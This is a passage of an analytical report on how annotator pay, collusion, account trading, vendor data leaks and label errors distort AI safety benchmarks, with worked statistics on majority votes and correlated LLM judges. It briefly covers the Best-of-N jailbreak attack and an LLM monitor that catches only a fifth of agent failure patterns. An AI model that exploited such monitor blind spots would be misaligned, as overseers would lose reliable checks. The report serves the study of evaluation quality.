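A strict timer turns hourly pay back into a piece rate. If the vendor offers $12 an hour but pays for at most ten minutes per task, the annotator earns at most $2 per task. When careful work takes fifteen minutes, the annotator has to rush or work five minutes unpaid. The timer also makes the vendor's time records less informative, because annotators learn to submit close to the limit. An annotator who gets an answer from a chatbot in two minutes and waits another eight has the same time record as one who worked for ten.

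### Bonuses for agreement

A vendor can also pay a bonus to annotators whose labels match their colleagues' labels. This encourages care when careful people usually agree, because reading the item is then the best way to predict what others will choose. It backfires when most people are likely to miss something.

Suppose annotators earn a 50-cent bonus when their label matches that of one colleague chosen at random. A chatbot gives friendly, well-organized advice on cleaning a bathroom, but one step near the end would produce a toxic gas. An annotator spots the problem but expects only three in ten colleagues to read that far. Labeling the response "unsafe" would earn 15 cents on average and labeling it "safe" would earn 35 cents, so the annotator makes more money by submitting a label they know is wrong.

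The bonus makes labels worse on items with a hidden danger, where a buyer most needs a careful human reader. The data may even look better to the buyer, because inter-annotator agreement rises as annotators get better at guessing one another's answers. The arithmetic doesn't show how often annotators give in to the temptation to guess.

### Payment when the model fails

To discourage lazy templates, a buyer could pay only for prompts that make the model fail, but someone then has to decide what counts as a failure. In the Anthropic project, reviewers reread 1,000 attacks and judged whether each had succeeded. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker, measured by Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was only 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 on a yes-or-no basis. If annotators had been paid based on these judgments, their pay would have depended partly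 on who reviewed their work.

Questions with reference answers avoid this problem, because software can check whether the model's answer matches. But they create another, as Humanity's Last Exam illustrates. This benchmark tests knowledge in fields such as mathematics, chemistry and the humanities, not safety. Its writers were mostly academics competing for prizes rather than vendors' contractors, but it is still useful here because several teams have checked its answers.

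The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam. The center's announcement, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could become a coauthor of the paper, and those with more accepted questions would appear higher in the author list. The announcement told contributors to avoid trick questions.

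For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a question had to stump leading language models before it went to human reviewers. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed this test. The expert reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a writer's reasoning if this would take more than five minutes.

A contributor can pass such a test in at least three ways: by writing a question that is too hard for the models, writing a misleading one, or supplying a wrong reference answer. A wrong reference answer is very effective because a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. One question in the exam was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. It asked how often the second model should accept the draft if both are the same model. The reference answer was less than 100% of the time,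 because of small numerical differences in how the hardware runs the two steps. In theory the rate is exactly 100%, so a model that gave the theoretical answer would have failed.

This filter concentrates errors even if every contributor is honest. Suppose that each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and that 5% had wrong reference answers. The models would fail nearly all of those 3,500 questions, because a model is unlikely to make the same mistake as the writer. Those questions would make up about 27% of the 13,000 that went to review. This would happen even with unpaid volunteers, but prizes can add to the effect by giving contributors a reason to keep adjusting a question until the models fail, and then stop without asking whether the models might be right.

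### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, used human experts and its own software to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that about 29% had answers that conflicted with the published literature (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter. The reference answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Laboratories have made only a handful of oganesson atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and does not appear in published tables of terrestrial gases. It said that requiring questions to defeat the models encouraged "gotcha" questions like this one.

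Phan and colleagues then ran their own checks and revised their paper. They report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The subset's figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count against an answer. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to object. Disagreement is also weaker evidence than a demonstrated error, because experts can be wrong about hard questions.

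The largest audit is *HLE-Verified* by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese company Alibaba. They checked all 2,500 questions, accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions corrected only the formatting or the accompanying explanation, not the answer itself. Wrong answers were still common. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 36.8% had an invalid reference answer, although more than 92% of the questions themselves were sound.

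The corrections raised the models' scores by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 33% to 43% on the full text-only set, and from 14% to 52% on questions where the auditors had changed the problem or the answer. The errors had made all the models look less knowledgeable, but correcting them didn't change the order of the seven models in the published results, apart from breaking a tie.

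Some of the gain may come from the audit method. Zhai and colleagues used language models to flag suspicious items and suggest repairs, which could have moved the reference answers toward the answers models tend to produce. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

None of the audits compared paid with unpaid contributors, so they can't separate the effect of the prizes from that of the filter. The filter alone is reason for buyers of safety data to be cautious. If a vendor accepts only prompts that produce an "unsafe" response, and the annotator who wrote the prompt also judges the response, the easiest way to get paid is to call a harmless response unsafe. Benchmark scores would then exaggerate how dangerous the models are. This inference extends findings from a knowledge test to safety data, but it assumes only that annotators respond to the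 same incentive.

### Unpaid time, unclear standards and closed projects

Vendors create some of these incentives when they don't pay annotators for time spent waiting for tasks. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. A person with the survey's median of 29 paid hours at $15, plus eight unpaid hours of waiting, makes less than $12 an hour. When tasks appear, that person has good reason to finish as many as possible before they run out.

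Getting hired can take unpaid work as well. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account by someone from the television industry, describes 20 unpaid hours of tests before a contract at $52 an hour. If the contract provides 40 hours of work, the pay averages about $35 an hour once the tests are counted. Unpaid tests may also discourage cheating, since a banned annotator would have to repeat them elsewhere.

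Projects can end without warning. Ettinger, in *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors*, reports that Scale AI dropped more than 1,000 project workers at once, citing a "shift in business strategy". Some said they lost access while typing. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* describes another case, in which some workers heard that their project was in a "ramp-down", while others suspected that the real reason was their complaints about pay and conditions. Closures like these reduce an account's future value, which in the worked example is the only reason a purely self-interested annotator stays honest.

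Wrongful bans have a similar effect. If a vendor bans honest annotators as often as dishonest ones, the threat of a ban gives nobody a reason to be honest. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that internal files Scale had left open to the public marked some workers as "cheating" and others as mistakenly banned. A worker quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* earned $20 to $30 on Outlier, a platform that Scale owns, then received an email about an unspecified breach of policy, lost the account and never got the money. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

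Vendors have a reason to keep their standards vague. Reviewers on OpenAI projects must not reveal why they suspect AI use, to avoid teaching cheaters what to hide. But honest annotators under suspicion don't learn what to change either. People without training or feedback tend to copy whatever passed last time, so they can produce poor data even when they mean to do the job well. These causes are plausible given the accounts of working conditions, but the accounts don't measure label quality, so it is unclear how much bad data the causes explain.

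### Random choices and sabotage

One of the contractors who spoke to Cox had worked on models for various AI companies. The contractor said they sometimes paid no attention and chose responses at random, and at other times deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the model's training. They weren't sure this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating responses too.

A piece rate rewards choosing at random, which takes little effort. Sabotage takes more effort, because the annotator has to read the responses to know which is worst, and it does more damage. Suppose careful annotators pick the better of two responses 80% of the time. If one annotator in ten chooses at random, the share of correct labels falls from 80% to 77%. If that annotator instead works carefully and then submits the opposite choice, it falls to 74%, which is twice the loss.

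A contractor who consistently sabotages labels is easier to find than one who labels at random, because the saboteur's labels contradict other people's far more often than chance would predict. A vendor could even reverse those labels and recover some of the information, which is impossible with random labels. Someone who alternates between the two, as this contractor apparently did, would be harder to identify than a consistent saboteur.

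The contractor is a single anonymous source, and the article doesn't indicate whether the ratings concerned safety. Others might mislabel data out of resentment. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. That belief alone is weak evidence of deliberate mislabeling, and higher pay might do little to sway someone who objects to the work itself.

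### Whether better pay improves the data

According to the worked example, better pay should help if the vendor checks the work and the project lasts. Anthropic's early red-teaming project used both kinds of pay, but it is a poor test of this prediction. Besides the 307 workers on Mechanical Turk, it had 17 from the freelance platform Upwork, who earned $20 an hour. The two groups came from different labor markets, and 17 people are too few for a reliable comparison.

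Ganguli and colleagues recruited only from Upwork for the later review of the attacks. They kept in regular contact with the reviewers on Slack and asked about their well-being, and reviewers described the work as fun. Agreement among reviewers on whether an attack had succeeded still reached only 0.55. They had to judge how far the attacker had made the AI "say something bad", a phrase that reviewers could interpret differently even under good working conditions.

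Humanity's Last Exam offered up to $5,000 for a question and still ended up with many wrong answers, so generous rewards don't prevent errors when they depend on the wrong outcome. A buyer could use a small batch to test whether a different pay rule would help before placing a large order. The vendor would randomly assign annotators to a piece rate or an hourly wage with the same expected earnings, and give both groups the same items. Independent experts would then grade the results without knowing which group produced them.

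## Shared answers, accounts and test items

Inter-annotator agreement, majority votes and gold questions all assume that each annotator works alone, so they can fail when annotators share answers. An experiment on pay rules would fail too if annotators in one group passed their answers to the other. Annotators can also share test items that the buyer believes are new, or share accounts, so that the buyer doesn't know who did the work.

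### Copied answers and leaked gold questions

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of research, defines colluding workers as people who share information to gain an advantage. Two annotators who are supposed to label the same batch might each do half and copy the rest from each other. They save half their time and agree on every item. If a third annotator works alone and the buyer takes the majority label, the third has no influence because the first two always form a majority.

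Annotators can also identify gold questions by comparing the items they've seen. Suppose 100 annotators label 10,000 ordinary items, and the vendor assigns each item to three of them at random. Everyone also gets the same 20 gold questions, so each annotator sees about 320 items. Three annotators who compare their lists will have all 20 gold questions in common but, on average, only 0.06 ordinary items. They can then answer those 20 carefully and guess on the other 300. This is harder if the vendor draws each annotator's gold questions from a large pool.

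One person with three accounts can do this alone. Computer scientists call using many false identities a Sybil attack. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) warns that such attackers may identify gold questions and disguise themselves to avoid detection.

Annotators have another reason to coordinate if their pay depends on how their answers relate to other people's, as in peer prediction, which scores annotators without knowing the true answers. If they all gave every item the same label, a well-designed scoring rule would treat the labels as uninformative. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) describes a way around this, in which workers agree to give one label to odd-numbered tasks and the other to even-numbered tasks. Their labels then vary and match perfectly without anyone reading the tasks. The paper proposes assigning tasks at random and shuffling the numbers. That defeats a code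 based on task numbers, but annotators could still base one on the text, such as whether a prompt starts with a vowel.

*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tested the effect of collusion by adding artificial workers to existing sets of labels until half of all labels were malicious. In one version, the added workers answered at random. In the other, they all gave the same randomly chosen label to each item. The paper's weighted voting method outperformed a simple majority vote, and by more against the colluders than against the random workers. This makes sense, since a majority vote averages out only random errors. Half is an extreme share, though, and the experiment doesn't measure how common collusion is.

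*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) treats collusion as a strategy that a group of workers chooses for the group's benefit. But people also copy without wanting to manipulate the result, and *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites research on "non-adversarial collusion" from as early as 2014. For example, a new annotator may not know whether a chatbot's sympathetic but vague reply to a suicidal user counts as "safe". The annotator asks in the project's chat channel, an experienced colleague answers, and twenty people follow the advice. This improves the labels if the colleague is right, but otherwise all twenty people make the same mistake. Either way, the 21 labels the buyer paid for reflect only one person's judgment.

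Vendors have good reason to let annotators discuss items with each other, because it helps them apply a rubric consistently. A buyer who wants to measure independent agreement therefore needs the labels annotators gave before they talked.

Contractors could clearly share answers, and doing so would damage the data. None of this research measured how often vendors' contractors do it, so its frequency in commercial safety projects is unknown.

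### Accounts for sale and rent

The evidence of a trade in annotators' accounts is more direct. Vendors often pay according to local wages, so an account registered in the United States or Europe is valuable to someone in a poorer country. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters used false names to contact people who advertised accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. The accounts were for Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific, among others.

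A man with a Kenyan phone number, "Felix", wanted someone in Spain to help him open an Outlier account. He claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day for work. He planned to connect through a residential proxy, which would make his traffic appear to come from a home in Spain and is harder to detect than an ordinary VPN. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so they didn't find out whether the account would have passed the check.

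The reporters also tried to buy an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The seller asked for $70, then another $30, then another $50. The reporters paid $100 and got nothing. Someone else offered them an Indian account for $25.

Renting accounts seems to work better. When the reporters advertised for people to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings, six people in Kenya responded. One showed them a Canadian account and said that he had used it the previous week and that its owner let him keep half the money. Another gave them project names and the address of the Italian proxy he used. A third claimed to manage a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

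Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reported that at least 100 Facebook groups were selling access to real and fake accounts. After the outlet alerted Meta, the company removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. The leading vendors ban account sales and say they have safeguards against them. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work, Outlier did not answer directly. A spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that the company also monitors behavior and deactivates suspicious accounts. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said it had started banning significantly more people.

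These investigations show that many people offer to trade accounts, and that at least some of the offers are scams. They don't show what share of a vendor's work comes from traded accounts. The sellers had reason to exaggerate, and screenshots are easy to fake.

Someone using a rented account may still do good work. The man with the Canadian account said that accounts get suspended for poor work, so he has a reason to be careful. But the buyer's records will be wrong about who did the labeling. If a refusal benchmark needs Italian speakers to judge whether an insult is offensive in Italy, someone in Nairobi using an Italian account may answer carefully but still be guessing about Italian attitudes. Verifying a law degree doesn't help if the lawyer then rents out the account. And if one person labels the same item from three accounts, the file will show three people agreeing.

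The trade also weakens the threat of a ban. In the earlier worked example, cheating paid if the account was worth less than $160. If a working replacement really cost $100, a banned cheater would lose at most $100 and the time spent getting a new account. Scale AI's spammers reportedly got back in even more cheaply by using a VPN.

AlgorithmWatch notes a less commercial kind of sharing, in which family members who do online gig work may take turns on a single account. Their work might be good, but anyone who analyzes the account as one person would mistake a change of worker for a change of opinion.

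### Reused and resold items

The simplest way to reuse a test prompt is to change a few words. The Anthropic crowdworkers who swapped new words into a template did this openly, and the project's rules didn't stop them. In the stalking benchmark, an annotator could change "my ex-girlfriend" to "my ex-wife" and get paid twice. Software that looks for duplicates will find some of these reworded prompts within a batch. It won't catch a second version sold through another vendor, because neither buyer has the other's file.

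Vendors also openly resell whole datasets. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* offers more than 50,000 tasks in over 30 fields and describes them as "the same datasets used by the world's top AI labs". Invisible Technologies, another vendor, says exclusive training environments cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a set of files and programs, in which a model practices tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research group, each task comes with a grader that scores the model's work, and vendors often build and sell the tasks and environments together.

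Non-exclusive sales are legitimate, and for training data they may be a sensible way to save money. But if a benchmark maker buys items that a developer has already bought for training, the benchmark will test the developer's model on items it was trained on, possibly without either buyer knowing.

The market makes such overlaps likely. A study by the research organization SOMO, reported by Tech Policy Press, found that Amazon had 18 suppliers of data work and that the vendor Appen worked for every big technology company in the study except Google. Mercor, which already serves several rival American developers, plans to open an office in Asia and seek Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

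Vendors are also alleged to reuse material that a client paid to keep private. Plaintiffs in a class action accuse Mercor of training client models on materials that may belong to other companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor says it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits against it.

### Scale AI's public documents

Private items can also become public by accident. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to Ticong's summary of the investigation, the reporters reviewed 85 documents with thousands of pages. The documents included at least seven confidential manuals on the weaknesses of Google's chatbot Bard, labeled audio clips for Meta, and 700 prompts from an xAI project called "Xylophone", which aimed to improve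 conversations across many topics.

Some of the files were editable, so a stranger could have changed the instructions or the data, though Ticong doesn't report that anyone did. Scale said it was conducting a thorough investigation and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems.

The xAI prompts were for improving a model rather than testing it, and none of the files Ticong describes is a safety benchmark. But a vendor that keeps test prompts in the same kind of document could expose them in the same way, and the benchmark maker might never learn who had read them.

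### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A group calling itself Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists the alleged contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. More than 40,000 people may have had personal information exposed.

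The breach matters for benchmarks if the hackers also took test items and reference answers. Nolan described the theft of customers' datasets as unconfirmed. OpenAI told WIRED that it was investigating how its proprietary training data might have been exposed (*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets*, 2026). Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely.

The most specific claims come from weaker sources. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous analysis of two small sample files from the hackers, lists workspaces that apparently held graded model responses to Humanity's Last Exam and to AIME, a mathematics competition. Outside auditors already had 2,500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so a leak would matter mainly if it included unpublished ones. The blogger ajing (2026), who relied on public reports rather than the stolen files, says every task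 and reference answer in Mercor's own APEX benchmarks is now available to any buyer.

One of those benchmarks, APEX-Agents, was already public, so the breach could hardly have made things worse for it. It tests whether AI agents can do the work of bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Richards, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), who work at Mercor, released all 480 tasks with their grading rubrics and reference answers in January, two months before the attack. On the download page, *apex-agents*, Mercor asks people not to train models on the data without permission. The page recorded 24,803 downloads in one month.

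Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* says that the entire APEX-Agents dataset is open, but later says that "the full task set stays private so that models can't be trained on it." The second statement may refer to other benchmarks in the APEX family. Anyone interpreting an APEX-Agents score needs to know whether all of its tasks are public.

The hackers allegedly offered the data for $1 million on a non-exclusive basis, so several buyers could have obtained the same items. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, notes that outsiders don't know how much annotated data leaked. None of these accounts names a safety benchmark among the stolen files. Mercor's customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July, after the breach, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

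### How an exposed item raises a score

An exposed prompt affects a score only if it reaches a model's training data. A developer might collect it from a public web page, buy it in a resold dataset, or receive it from a contractor who remembers it from another project. If the correct response comes with it, training makes the model more likely to give that response to that prompt. The model may still respond as it did before when a user words a similar request differently.

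Suppose a model refuses 70% of the 500 harmful requests in a benchmark. Then 100 of those requests enter its training data, and it learns to refuse all of them. If it still refuses 70% of the other 400, its score rises to 76%, although it is no safer with requests it hasn't seen.

Programming tests provide good evidence of this problem. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. It also found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training. These problems came from public code, but a vendor's leak would have the same effect on scores.

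Memorization may be harder to notice on a refusal benchmark than on a coding benchmark. A model that reproduces a long bug fix word for word was probably trained on it, but a model could answer "I can't help with that" either because it memorized the item or because it detected the danger. Exposure doesn't guarantee a higher score, because the developer may filter out known test items, and a prompt without its reference answer teaches the model much less about how to respond.

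### Vendors that supply both the training data and the test

Even if no test item leaks, a model can have an advantage when the same people wrote the test and the model's training data. Mercor says in *Frontier data for frontier AI* that it develops both benchmarks and large training datasets, and that the top five AI labs use its services. The APEX-Agents page also offers datasets "built by the same expert network".

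In February 2026, Mercor announced that a model from the company Applied Compute, trained on Mercor's data, had taken first place in corporate law on APEX-Agents. Mercor presented this as a success for its data, and it may well be one, because good training tasks written by lawyers should make a model better at legal work. But the model could also have learned how Mercor's experts phrase assignments and what their rubrics reward, such as a certain order of points in a memo. It might also have trained on some of the test tasks, which were already public, though the announcement is no evidence that it did.

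A test written by lawyers with no connection to Mercor would help distinguish between these explanations. If the training raised the model's score by 15 points on APEX-Agents but only 5 on the independent test, and the two tests were equally difficult, much of the gain on APEX-Agents would probably come from familiarity with Mercor's style.

The same could happen with safety data. If the same annotators write the harmful requests for both training and testing, a model might learn to recognize the kinds of malicious users they tend to invent and fail with a real one who writes differently. Storing the files separately doesn't prevent this, because the annotators carry their habits from one project to the other. This is an inference from how vendors organize their work, and the APEX result concerns legal skill, not safety.

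Ownership can add another conflict of interest. Landymore reports that Scale AI helped create Humanity's Last Exam and that Meta later bought 49% of Scale for $14 billion. The exam tests Meta's models as well as those of its competitors. Outsiders can inspect the exam's public questions, which gives them some protection against favoritism. They would have much less with a private safety test from the same vendor, because they couldn't compare its items with the training data the vendor had sold.

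## How bad labels and copied items change a score

Most safety scores are percentages, such as the share of responses labeled "unsafe". Wrong labels change the score. Copied test items make the score less certain than the item count suggests, and copied labels keep the agreement statistics that buyers rely on from revealing mistakes.

### Label errors and rare failures

Suppose a share *p* of a model's responses is truly unsafe. Annotators mark some of the unsafe responses "safe" (the false-negative rate, FN) and some of the safe ones "unsafe" (the false-positive rate, FP). On average, the published rate will be:

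observed rate = *p*(1 − FN) + (1 − *p*)FP

As an illustration, take two models with true rates of 2% and 4%, and annotators who make 6% errors in each direction, close to the 6.16% average that auditors have found in safety datasets. The observed rates are:

- Model A: 0.02 × 0.94 + 0.98 × 0.06 = 7.8%
- Model B: 0.04 × 0.94 + 0.96 × 0.06 = 9.5%

Model B gives unsafe responses twice as often as Model A, but labeling errors make its published rate only about 1.2 times as high. These errors distort the comparison most when failures are rare, because nearly all the responses are safe and even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If the true rates were 20% and 40%, the same annotators would report 23.6% and 41.2%, which preserves most of the difference.

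False alarms also add noise. With 1,000 responses per model and perfect labels, the gap between 2% and 4% would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is statistically significant. With a 6% labeling error rate, the gap falls to 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The buyer would need about 3.5 times as many responses to see the difference as clearly.

Label errors can raise or lower a measured rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that these errors overstate true rates below FP / (FP + FN) and understate those above it, where FP and FN are the false positive and false negative rates. When the two error rates are equal, the dividing line is 50%. If annotators mislabeled 6% of refusals and 6% of non-refusals, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests would therefore appear to refuse only 92%.

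### Correcting the observed rate

A buyer who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. In the illustration, it turns model A's 7.8% back into 2%. But the result is very sensitive to the estimated false-positive rate. If the buyer estimated that rate at 5% instead of 6%, the corrected figure would be 3.1%, and at 7% it would be 0.9%.

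Lee and colleagues correct an LLM judge's scores by estimating its error rates from a calibration set, a sample that people have also labeled. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 30% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones. When it marks 30% of all answers correct, a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 calibration examples. An interval that wide can't distinguish 2% from 4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable as the judge gets worse, because the denominator approaches zero.

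A reported failure rate of zero is even harder to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and recognized only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a judge never raised a false alarm, multiplying its reported failure rate by five could correct for the failures it missed, but this would leave a rate of zero unchanged. The paper concludes that without independent human data, a 0% rate from the judge puts no limit on the true rate.

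### When rankings reverse

If annotators have the same false negative and false positive rates on every model's outputs, and the two rates add up to less than 100%, label errors shrink the differences between the models' scores but don't change their expected order. The order can still change by chance in a small sample.

Labeling errors systematically reverse the ranking of two models only when the error rates differ between them. Suppose model A explains its refusals in detail, and hurried annotators flag anything that mentions a dangerous chemical. If they wrongly flag 8% of A's safe responses but still 6% of B's, A's observed unsafe rate rises to 9.7%, just above B's 9.5%, even though A is actually half as likely to respond unsafely. Applying the same correction to both models wouldn't fix this, because it assumes that the error rates are equal.

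Safety judges seem to make different errors on different material. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers and annotators hired through the vendor Labelbox read 6,642 responses to harmful requests, all flagged as harmful by an LLM judge. They judged only 1,437 of them harmful. That share depends on the mix of attacks and models in the sample. However, four other safety judges also did poorly, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic.

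One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most likely to be harmful, so the judge has many chances to make a mistake. For example, if the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack with 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of at least one false success, compared with 0.1% for a single try. The paper finds that Best-of-N benefits disproportionately from false positives, and that correcting for them can considerably change how effective an attack appears.

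Rankings can also survive many errors. The best-known study of this, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), came out before chatbots became common. It checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged item the researchers sent them. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%. It was about 6% in ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, but an expert review that included unflagged images suggested the true figure was closer to 20%.

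Correcting or removing the known errors did little to change the ranking of 34 ImageNet models, and corrections to Humanity's Last Exam later had a similarly small effect on the order of seven language models. But on the mislabeled ImageNet images alone, switching to the corrected labels changed the order greatly. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce systematic labeling mistakes.

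Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labeled images to see how many errors it would take to change the models' ranking. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels when the share of mislabeled images rose from 2.9% to 9%. A buyer who relied on the original labels would have picked the wrong model. The 9% threshold applies to these particular image models, so it doesn't provide a safe error rate for refusal or honesty benchmarks.

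### Majority votes with copied answers

Buyers often collect three labels per item and take the majority, which works well when annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no items. The majority is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 51.2%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%), for a total of 89.6%. Any two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 64% + 4% = 68% of items.

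If two of the annotators instead paste every item into the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, they always outvote the third, so the majority is right only as often as the chatbot. The table compares these illustrative cases. The kappa column also assumes that the true answer is "yes" for half the items and that mistakes are equally common in both directions.

| Who copies | Majority is right | Average pairwise agreement | Average Cohen's kappa | Accuracy when all three agree |
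|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 89.6% | 68% | 0.36 | 98.5% |
| Two annotators | 80% | 79% | 0.57 | 94.1% |
| All three | 80% | 100% | 1.00 | 80% |

When annotators copy each other, agreement rises as accuracy falls, so high agreement isn't evidence of good labels. A buyer who compared two vendors by kappa, a measure of agreement, would choose the one whose annotators all copied. Keeping only the unanimous items doesn't help either, because when everyone copies, every item is unanimous, including the one in five that is wrong.

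Annotators who used different chatbots would presumably copy fewer of each other's mistakes, but research on panels of LLM judges suggests that the benefit would be small. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors, which is 1 if they always fail on the same items and 0 if their failures are unrelated, averaged 0.39. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly:

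*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With an average correlation of 0.391 between them, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in one dataset and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

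Some of this could reflect ambiguous sentences, on which people disagree too. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli also tried Dawid–Skene, a method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. On the main dataset it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. If most judges share a mistake, such a method cannot detect that the dissenter is right.

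People did better than chatbots in Kohli's comparison. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset and assuming the annotators were interchangeable. The comparison suggests that a buyer loses independent information when annotators hand the work to chatbots, even if the chatbots are equally accurate.

Newer models still tend to make the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 300 response pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, which made the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Their majority vote matched the reference answer in 68% of the pairs, compared with an average of 71% for the individual judges. On RewardBench, a more general set of response pairs, the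 same three models were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

Wrong reference labels could explain part of these correlations, because when a label is wrong, three judges who all give the right answer appear to make the same mistake. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong, and each judge also makes independent mistakes on 4% of items. The judges would appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference labels at random and found that the correlation barely changed, but they used five smaller, less accurate models, for which a few wrong labels matter much less.

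The number of effective votes measures how much random noise an average contains, but it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, as Hossain and colleagues point out. In the table's second row, the average error correlation is one-third, so the three annotators equal 1.8 effective votes by the formula, yet their majority is no better than the chatbot alone.

Ignoring the correlation between votes can also make a difference look significant when it isn't. Hossain and colleagues had each of the five smaller models compare pairs of responses under two prompts, which gave ten votes per pair. They then drew repeated samples of 100 pairs. For one category of questions, 28% of the samples showed a significant difference between the two sets of responses when every vote counted as separate evidence, but not when each pair counted once. For two other categories, this happened in at most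 2% of samples.

### Templates and effective sample size

Copied test items create a similar problem. If an annotator writes ten versions of one request, a model that refuses the first will probably refuse most of the others, so the later versions provide little new information. Suppose a benchmark has *n* items in groups of *m*, and the scores of two items in the same group have a correlation of *r*. Its effective sample size is:

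*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

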